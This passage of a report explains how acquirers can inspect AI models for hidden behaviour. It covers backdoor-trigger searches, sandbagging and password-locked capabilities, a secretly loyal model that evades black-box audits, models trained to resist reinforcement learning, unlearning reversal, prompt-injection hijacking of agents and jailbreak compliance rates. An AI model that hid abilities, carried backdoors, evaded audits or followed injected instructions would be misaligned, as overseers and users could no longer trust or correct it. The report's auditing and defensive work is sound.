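1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its internal activity in every layer at the end of each prompt.
2. Train the reference to reproduce that activity, by minimising the average of Σ‖r − s‖², where r and s are the two models' activity in a layer and the sum runs over the layers.
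3. Run both models on a separate, broader set of test prompts and measure how much they still disagree. One score is Σ(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between r and s in each layer.
4. Rank the test prompts by this score and read the ones at the top.

The ordinary prompts almost never trigger the hidden behaviour, so the reference model learns to imitate everything except that behaviour. The two models should then disagree most on prompts that trigger it or nearly do.

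The researchers tested every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect was the model that quoted Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, about 6 standard deviations above the average group, although none of the prompts in that group expressed the obsession that triggers the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional series was 2.7 standard deviations above the average. An inspector who saw both groups near the top could make a good guess at the trigger.

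The next table shows how well the method ranked the groups related to each hidden behaviour. A score of 1 means the most relevant groups came first.

| Suspect | Score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with backdoors | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| A model that sandbags on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| A model that cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Two released models with suspected political censorship | 0.30 and 0.22 | 0.16 |

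The perfect score may overstate how well the method detects cheating. Only one group was relevant, and the cheating model had received nearly all its later training on tasks of that kind, so the method may have detected the training rather than the cheating. The censorship results were weak, and for one of the two models no relevant group reached the top ten.

The method depends on having test prompts near the hidden behaviour. An AI model wrote most of the 518 groups of prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers asked for a few close to the triggers. Even nearby prompts don't always stand out. For two of the four backdoors the researchers planted themselves, prompts that narrowly failed to trigger the behaviour scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary ones. If the trigger is a random string, no prompt is near it in meaning. The inspector can then only hope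 to test a format that the behaviour affects, which is how the method detected the sandbagging model.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect to resemble the public model more closely. When the researchers tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the relevant group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% to 48% of the time. They tested this evasion on only that backdoor, and all their suspects had 7 to 9 billion weights. The method only ranks groups, so some group will come first even for a clean model, and a person has to decide whether that group is evidence of hidden behaviour.

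### Fast learning as a sign of hidden behaviour

A model that already behaves badly in rare situations may need less training to do so everywhere. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test. The inspector collects a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them for 100 steps, updating only a random share p of the trainable weights. An AI judge then scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. The result is the ratio

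R = score after training a share p / score after training all of them.

The inspector does the same with a control, either a similar model without the behaviour or a set of examples of an unrelated behaviour. A higher R for the suspect than for the control suggests that the behaviour was already there. The choice of p matters because with too few weights neither model learns anything, and with all of them both learn easily. The useful range was usually 3% to 25%.

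Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One ignored flaws in users' reasoning, for example, and another left out obvious risks. Each model had a control that always behaved well. Ten ways of prompting the models to reveal the behaviour did not distinguish them from their controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights did so for all five pairs. In a harder test without controls, fine-tuning matched four of the five models to their own behaviour, but failed on the one that left tasks unfinished.

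The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid release of new models. The researchers picked AuditBench models that showed their behaviour clearly, so these were favourable cases.

The main limitation is that the inspector has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. The test also does not show which situations trigger the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established its detection or false-positive rate. The test is most useful to an acquirer with a specific worry, such as a model that favours the supplier's own products.

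### What a failed search shows

Questioning a model at length and finding nothing can be weak evidence that it has no hidden behaviour, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) show in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even to the point of violence, in about 70% of test conversations. They almost never did so when the politician who would benefit was someone else.

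The researchers then tried five ways of prompting the models to reveal the loyalty, with different amounts of prior knowledge. No method detected it when the researchers knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew what kind of user would bring it out. When the prompts drew on the politician's name, individual methods succeeded in at most 17% of attempts on these models. When they drew on both the name and the kind of user, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before anyone had trained it to be loyal, so even apparent successes need to be compared with results from a control.

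An inspector could try every plausible combination, but testing 100 politicians in 50 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did better. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples it rated most worrying were poisoned.

A large number of clean conversations can be misleading if few of them touch the subject that brings out the hidden behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 70% of conversations about some subject, and one in 10,000 of the inspector's conversations raises it, the inspector has about a 14% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 2,100 conversations. If the acquirer's users raise the subject equally often, they will see the behaviour about 70 times in every million conversations.

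The AuditBench detection rates can be used to estimate roughly how much a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden behaviour and that the investigator never raises a false alarm. At a detection rate of 58%, a clean result lowers the chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 240. At 22%, the average for the hardest models, it lowers the chance only to about 1 in 130. Both figures are probably optimistic for an investigator like the one in AuditBench, which had ten guesses and knew there was something to find.

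A search that finds nothing can be more informative when it targets a specific behaviour, because the inspector can test whether the search would detect it. For example, an acquirer worried that a model favours the supplier's products could train a copy of the base model to have that bias, then ask someone to search both models without knowing which is which. If the search misses the planted bias, finding nothing in the supplier's model is very little evidence that the bias is absent.

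## Testing for dangerous capabilities that do not show

A model can have a capability and never use it. Suppose an acquirer asks a model to find the flaw in some network software and gets a useless answer. The model may be unable to do better, or it may need a different prompt, some tools or an hour of further training.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across typical examples of a task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt that supplies the ability doesn't count as reasonable. For translation from French, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a dictionary. An inspector who doesn't know a prompt that works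 won't see the capability, even though the model possesses it. This definition of possessing a capability excludes those that would appear only after a little training, but anyone who holds the weights should count those too.

### Four reasons why a capability stays hidden

A supplier can hide a capability with a password lock, by training the model to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. The model then performs poorly on the acquirer's tests but works at full strength for anyone who knows the password. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from testers. The other three causes don't require dishonesty.

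Safety training hides a capability when it teaches the model to refuse. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a copy trained further, partly to stop it refusing, scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%.

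A developer may also try to remove dangerous knowledge and only partly succeed. The usual method, called unlearning, is further training meant to leave the model as if it had never seen certain data. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) argues that existing methods often leave the knowledge in place and create neurons that stop the model from showing it. Later training can then bring the knowledge back, even training on unrelated data. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that attackers in an experiment recovered "unlearned" facts by training the model on a completely independent set of facts. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the networks it studied, unrelated training moved the weights almost straight back along the path the erasure had taken.

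An acquirer can reverse unlearning by accident. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that every harmless dataset tested partly reversed the unlearning, and that the effect was stronger when the data overlapped more with what the developer had removed. A supplier could truthfully say that its model failed every test on dangerous viruses, and a hospital could then restore some of the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the model on ordinary biology.

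Finally, the testers may not have asked well enough. Some earlier language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. More often, the model needs a tool or a worked example that the testers did not provide, or more attempts than they allowed. The acquirer then gets a score that is too low, even though nobody has hidden anything.

### Why a little training can be enough

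Elicitation by fine-tuning gets around most of these causes, even if the inspector doesn't know which one applies. The inspector trains the model on correct answers to a few problems of the relevant kind, then tests it on new ones. If the model has already learned the subject, the training only has to change when it uses that skill, whereas a model that has never learned the subject learns very little about one problem from the worked answer to another.

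A small amount of training can recover an ability that a model has been trained to hide. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore the full ability without the password by training the models on demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

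The method worked less well with poor demonstrations. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model often stayed far below its full ability, however many it received. This seriously limits the method if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone available to write demonstrations.

An inspector who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its better attempts, but this works only if the model sometimes produces good ones. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked coding ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the model was imitating one that could solve hardly any of the problems. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to deliberately resist reinforcement learning, and several did. However, fine-tuning on correct examples quickly restored their performance, and adding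 noise to the weights exposed the resistance.

All these researchers hid the capabilities themselves, mostly by brief fine-tuning, which may be easier to undo than whatever hides a capability in practice. In a small test by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had been locked from the start of their training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples.

### The UK sandbagging game

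In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of a game about sandbagging that it ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Another team of the same size had to say which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports these verdicts:

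| Model | What the first team did | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it imitate a weaker model on most tests | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Made it underperform on one set of security puzzles | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Left its ability alone but made it overuse double negatives | False alarm | False alarm |
| Maple | Left its ability alone but made it switch languages while reasoning | False alarm | Cleared |
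| Yew | Padded a small model to make it look larger | False alarm | False alarm |

In the first phase the inspectors had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. They read transcripts with the help of AI agents and tried many prompts, including Bible verses. They were right about one model in five. They also wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

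Cedar was hard to catch because the first team had trained it to match a real weaker model's probabilities for each next word, so its wrong answers looked like genuine failures. Prompting did not help, since many prompts raised the scores of harmless models at least as much as Cedar's. The inspectors also wrongly suspected Yew, which was a copy of the small model they had been given as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. They expected more from a model of its apparent size, and gave a 95% probability that it was sandbagging.

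The inspectors also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell honest statements from deceptive ones. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, and the inspectors would have done somewhat better if they had trusted them. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the inspectors had no straightforward way to correct for this. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such probes behave differently from model to model and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another.

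In the second phase, the inspectors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They usually trained a model on a single correct answer from a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores above those its password unlocked, and the inspectors identified it as a sandbagger. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the security puzzles, so they trained it on other tasks. Its performance on the puzzles did not improve, and they dropped their suspicion of Oak, which had been correct. After the game, researchers found that training Oak on one demonstration from the puzzles would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Inspectors therefore have to train a model on the task they are worried about, because a model that underperforms only on certain tasks may not reveal this when trained on others. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help with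 either sandbagger.

Fine-tuning also improved harmless models. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so the inspectors kept suspecting it. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after seeing one game, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could copy the winning ones. A large gain after training therefore doesn't show that anyone hid the ability. An acquirer that wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why the first score was low, since it can use the higher one.

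The game involved one team of inspectors and only two sandbaggers in its main round, so it is too small to estimate a detection rate. The inspectors did much better in an earlier practice round, when the opposing team made only a token effort to fool them. In that round, they caught one sandbagger, had moderate suspicions about the other and raised no false alarms.

### Adding noise to the weights

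Another way to look for sandbagging is to add small random numbers to the weights. This normally makes a model worse. But if the habit of underperforming is more fragile than the skill beneath it, a little noise may break the habit first, and the score rises before it falls. The usual measure is

ξ = best score at any noise level / score without noise.

A ratio well above 1 is suspicious. In models that researchers had only told to underperform, the ratio was typically around 2. Researchers tested the game's two sandbaggers after the game, and the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. That difference is too small to judge a single model by, and measuring it takes many runs at different noise levels.

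Such methods may be more useful for choosing which tasks to test by fine-tuning. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which identified the test format that one sandbagging model responded to, could also help with this choice. An inspector who has the weights can then train the model on those tasks directly.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers often test a model's safety by counting how many harmful requests it refuses, but users can train a model to stop refusing if its weights are public. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore trained copies of the larger version to be as capable of harm as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

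Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, then trained it further on tasks and tools from each field. They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

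The first step cut refusals to almost zero without reducing the model's general ability. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model now answered the questions. Cybersecurity scores hardly changed, because the original model had never refused those tasks and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that the extra training did not fix. Overall, the trained copies scored below o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field.

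The exercise is a good example for other developers because it tested what a capable attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few outsiders could have matched at the time. However, OpenAI designed and judged the test itself, and it wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might have drawn more dangerous capability out of the model.

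### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

If a model solves a hard security puzzle in a test, it has the skill to do so, provided that it did not find the answer somewhere. OpenAI blocked websites with published solutions for this reason. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because the inspector's method may not have been good enough to reveal it.

An inspector can miss a capability simply by making too few attempts. If a model succeeds on 1% of independent attempts, an inspector who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance. OpenAI estimated that its model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles at least once. That many attempts would attract attention on somebody else's live system, but nobody would notice them on software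 that the attacker has downloaded.

Results from failed tests also go out of date. A Phase I assessment of land expires partly because the land can change. A downloaded model's weights stay the same, but people find better prompts, build better tools and write better demonstrations. The demonstrations in the sandbagging game came from Anthropic's strongest models of mid-2025. An inspector who repeated the exercise now could use much stronger models, and might bring out abilities that the earlier models could not. A report that a model failed a test is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the date, the number of attempts, the tools and whether the inspector fine-tuned the model.

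### Test scores and practical help

Even an accurate score may be a poor measure of how much a model would help someone cause harm. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

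*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined the question in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. All had internet access, and about half also had the leading models of the time, with some safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

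The trial found no significant benefit, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

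The contrast with the computer-based study still suggests that a model which beats experts on written questions may help a beginner in the laboratory much less than its score implies. Laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it. That warning matters to an acquirer in late 2026 because the models in the trial are more than a year old.

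### What an acquirer can afford

An ordinary acquirer with the weights can afford a basic fine-tuning test. It can choose harmless tasks close to the ability that worries it, such as practice security puzzles, and collect a few correct answers. It can then train a copy of the model on those answers and measure how much the score rises. It should do the same with a trusted model of similar size to learn how much improvement is normal. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes more elaborate methods for unlocking a model, but notes that fine-tuning already elicits hidden capability for anyone who has the weights.

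The main cost is skilled labour. The inspectors in the sandbagging game spent up to 240 person-hours on five models, or about 48 hours each, and still ran out of time. An acquirer with one model and one specific worry could probably do better with the same amount of labour. It can check its method by password-locking a copy of a public model and seeing whether a colleague who doesn't know the password can unlock it. If the acquirer plans to fine-tune the model, it should test again afterwards, in case the training restores something the developer tried to remove.

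A customer who can only send requests can't do any of this unless the supplier offers fine-tuning as a service or runs the test for the customer. Otherwise the customer has to rely on prompts and transcripts, and the inspectors did poorly with those in the first phase of the game.

Testing for serious biological danger is best left to government institutes, some of which already evaluate foreign models, and a few specialist firms. Training a model on good demonstrations would require experts to write down dangerous knowledge, and the trained model would itself be a hazard that someone had to guard. OpenAI did not release its trained copies. A laboratory trial is even less feasible, since the one by Hong and colleagues took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

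How much of this testing an acquirer needs depends on how it would use the results. If the weights are already public, a company that uses the model to sort invoices adds little to the danger by keeping a copy, because anyone who wants the hidden ability can download the model too. If the weights are private, the results affect how carefully the company must guard them and whether it can safely publish a fine-tune. A company acquiring private weights should ask the supplier whether anyone has tried to draw out the model's most dangerous abilities, when, and on which version. The version matters because a test of the base model does not cover abilities added by later training.

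## Current practice and the models in circulation

There is little public evidence that companies search a model for hidden behaviour before they adopt it. Companies keep records of their purchases confidential, so most published material on them is lawyers' advice. Congress has produced better evidence. In April 2026 two House committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into where the models came from, how their developers trained them, and how companies acquire them.

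### What companies do and what lawyers advise

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on US servers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news site's account of the committees' findings, reports that one version is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Cost is a poor guide to risk, because a model that costs little to run may still have access to customer records.

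Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so neither had a supplier to question or a warranty to enforce. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the Apache licence. Both licences provide the work "as is".

An acquirer with a contract can ask for a warranty, which is a promise that a statement about the model is true, and claim damages if the statement is false. Software contracts often include a promise that the product contains no malicious code. A supplier could argue that this does not cover a backdoor like the Beech trial redirect, because the model learned the behaviour from examples rather than from code someone wrote. Sellers also tend to limit their promises to what they know, cap the damages and set a deadline for claims. Suppose a buyer pays $40 million for a company, with damages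 capped at 10% and claims allowed for 18 months. If an attacker first uses the trigger in month 20, the buyer recovers nothing. If the attacker first uses it in month 10, the buyer recovers at most $4 million, and only if the seller knew about the backdoor or gave a warranty that was not limited to what it knew.

*Artificial Intelligence and Open Source Data and Software*, a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that many open-source projects have no security team or formal review, and that users may have little recourse after an incident. The warning is sensible, but the guide does not show how many acquirers heed it.

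Documentation often gives an acquirer little to check. NVIDIA, which offers the Chinese model Kimi K3 to its customers, lists the amount of training text, how it was collected and the labelling as "undisclosed". Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. As explained earlier, even an accurate summary cannot show that the data was clean.

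### Files that run code

The easiest technical check is to look at the file format. For years, many developers saved models with pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, which can include function calls. Ordinary model files use these calls to rebuild their tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to run system commands and take control of the computer as soon as someone loads the model.

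Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. The file lists each table's name, shape and position, and the rest is numbers. An acquirer can easily insist on this format. However, some models come with their own Python code because they use an unusual design, and running that code is dangerous whatever format holds the weights.

Scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and flag calls to risky functions. An essay in War on the Rocks reports that by April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Protect AI had scanned about 1.4 million model repositories by then, so it had flagged just under 4% of them.

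Many of these flags are probably harmless, since honest developers also use functions that an attacker could misuse, but some attacks are real. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose files opened a connection to an outside computer, which would have let an attacker control the machine that loaded them. The attacker had put the malicious instructions at the start of deliberately broken files. The site's scanner could not process these files properly and missed the attack, but Python carries out instructions in order, so it reached the malicious ones before the error.

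Protect AI's scans look for unsafe code and file structures, so they would pass a model with the redirect if it were saved as safetensors. The essay is therefore wrong to cite Protect AI's figure as evidence that backdoors in model weights are already common among open models.

### Signatures and bills of materials

An acquirer also needs to know that it received the files the supplier meant to send. The supplier runs the model's files through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The acquirer recomputes the fingerprint and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature. In 2025 an industry group that included Google and NVIDIA released a common method for signing models this way.

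A signature would help against an attack that the French company Mithril Security demonstrated in 2023. Its researchers edited a public language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but otherwise behaved almost normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter off from EleutherAI, the original developer. Someone who downloaded the copy and checked for EleutherAI's signature would have found it missing or mismatched.

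But a signature shows only who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, not that the model is safe. The contractor in the Beech trial example could plant the redirect, or unknowingly train on someone else's poisoned examples, and still produce a valid signature. With the signature on record, though, the contractor could not easily claim later that somebody else had altered the model after delivery.

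Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, shows the need for a bill of materials, or list of a model's components. Anysphere built it on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Bot Mutiny reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base. Before then, a customer who wanted to avoid Moonshot's models, or to look up what others had found in them, would not have known that Composer 2 was built on one.

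A bill that includes the base model's fingerprint also lets an inspector who has the fine-tune's weights subtract the right base model's weights from them. The bill cannot list what the supplier does not know about, such as a few hundred poisoned documents in somebody else's training data. It also depends on the supplier's honesty, although an acquirer with the weights can test the claim about the base. If the claim is true, most of the fine-tune's weights should be very similar to the base model's.

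### Government tests of released models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published the most detailed official tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It concluded that the DeepSeek models were behind the American ones on performance, cost and security.

CAISI tested whether AI agents could be hijacked by malicious instructions hidden in material they read while working, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. In another test, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American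 models.

These results are a good reason not to give R1-0528 access to email without other protection. They are weak evidence of sabotage, because a developer that simply spent less on safety training would probably get similar results. The evaluation also served a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, announced it as proof that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to compare them with tests from elsewhere.

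*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, reports that a Chinese state research institute assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. The institute rated two high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". It anonymised most of its results, so an acquirer cannot always tell which model had which fault.

CAISI has continued to test Chinese models as they appear. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found in November 2025 that the Moonshot model was the most capable Chinese model at its release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* followed in May 2026.

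In its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, NIST explains how it now tests for hijacking. The testers start with 31 publicly known attacks. For each combination of model, malicious task and type of material (emails, calendar events or documents), they find the attack that works best on practice scenarios, then measure its success rate on new ones. This is fairer than using the same attack on every model, because a developer may have trained its model to resist that attack. Zhipu had reported no results for this kind of test.

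The tests of Kimi K3, Moonshot's later model, focused on how it could help an attacker. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute gave it a simulated company network to break into. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 typically stopped around step 11 and the leading American models around 28.5. The later steps are harder, so the step counts don't show what share of the work each model completed. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if directed to do so and given initial access. According to NIST, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting this.

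These tests can all reveal careless engineering and dangerous capability but, like other ordinary tests, they would miss a backdoor unless a tester happened to enter its trigger.

### Why the word "Tibet" made code less secure

In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported behavior in a widely used model, DeepSeek-R1, that looks a little like a response to a trigger. In CrowdStrike's tests, the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Without such a mention, 19% of its answers had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

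CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of the context and ran each combination five times. With 250 answers for each variation, the 27.2% has a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points. Picking one of the largest increases among so many variations also tends to exaggerate the effect. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Several explanations don't require anyone to have planned it. CrowdStrike's preferred explanation starts from Chinese rules that require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training a model to follow these rules may teach it to treat words like "Tibet" as bad, which may then affect its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Other researchers have seen a similar effect from narrow training, where models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave hostile answers to ordinary questions.

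The model may also have been partly refusing, writing careless code because it was reluctant to help. In CrowdStrike's tests, it declined to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, about 45% of the time. The Washington Post's report on an earlier round of the tests, in September 2025, supports this explanation. The share of unsafe answers for industrial control systems rose from 22.8% to 42.1% when the prompt said that the user was the Islamic State. Many developers train their models not to help that group, so the increase is not evidence of a plan to harm Beijing's opponents. A third possibility is that the training data contained worse code in projects that mentioned these places or groups.

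CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. An acquirer may not need to know whether it was deliberate, since a flaw in the code is equally dangerous whatever caused it. The acquirer can repeat its own coding tasks with "Tibet" changed to "Nepal" and see whether the flaws become less common. This test takes little effort because the suspicious words are already known, which is not the case for most hidden behaviour.

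### Whether anyone has found a planted backdoor

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have shown publicly that a widely used model contains a deliberately planted backdoor. The known examples are models that researchers altered for experiments or demonstrations. Malicious code has also been found in model files, but that is a different problem.

Official warnings describe hidden hazards in Chinese models only as a possibility. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, stating that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The public finding on security in the House committees' report, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) words it, is only that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations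 may not detect". The report also has a classified annex, so the government may know more than it has published.

The lack of a known case is some evidence that popular models don't contain crude backdoors, because thousands of people have used, examined and retrained these models. It is much weaker evidence against carefully hidden backdoors, because few people have run the searches described in earlier sections on released models, and those searches miss a lot even when researchers know that something is there.

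In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer. A backdoor in a model's weights need not cause a delay, because the model does the same amount of calculation for each token whether or not the trigger is present. There may also be no readable code to confirm a suspicion.

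### The dispute over Chinese models

The committees' chairmen published their report on 20 November 2026. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen also want a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and systematic tests of Chinese models.

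The chairmen's main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio, because a company can download it once, alter it, rename it and put it in other products. Composer 2 supports this argument. But DoorDash's answers suggest that replacing a model may be easier than finding it. The company said one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately.

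Much of the report is about other dangers. The chairmen object that Chinese developers copied the abilities of American models, and that cheap models will make American companies dependent on China. They also point out that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for about $4,400. Doing so reduced its refusals from roughly 95% of requests to between 3% and 6%. But a criminal can download that model whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen. These dangers may be good reasons for a policy, but an American company would not take them on by using a model for customer support.

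The case for judging models by origin is stronger for hidden behaviour. No feasible inspection can rule out every backdoor. An attacker can design one to defeat a known test, but cannot so easily change which government has power over the developer. The chairmen argue that these developers increasingly answer to Beijing. If a government could order a developer to plant a backdoor and keep it secret, the developer's good reputation would be weak evidence that its models are free of backdoors.

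But a model's origin is also an imperfect guide. A poisoned web page can end up in an American company's training data, and an American contractor can plant a redirect. Some of the government's objections to DeepSeek also depend on how people use it. The Department of Homeland Security worried about servers in China and security flaws in an iPhone app. Neither matters to an organisation that runs downloaded weights on its own computers with no outside connection, but a backdoor in those weights would still matter.

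Complying with a ban also requires the information that acquirers lack. The order on DeepSeek covers other companies' products built with its models, so an agency has to know which models are in the products it acquires. If some suppliers do not disclose their base models, a ban may remove only the products of suppliers that disclose using a banned one.

Software companies have objected to restrictions on open models in general. BSA (2026), a trade group for software makers, says such restrictions would raise costs and reduce competition, and that policy should weigh the risks of both open and closed models. Dille (2026) reports that BSA again urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an open letter arguing that the United States needs a strong open ecosystem of its own. These companies have a commercial interest in cheap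 models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to get lower initial costs.

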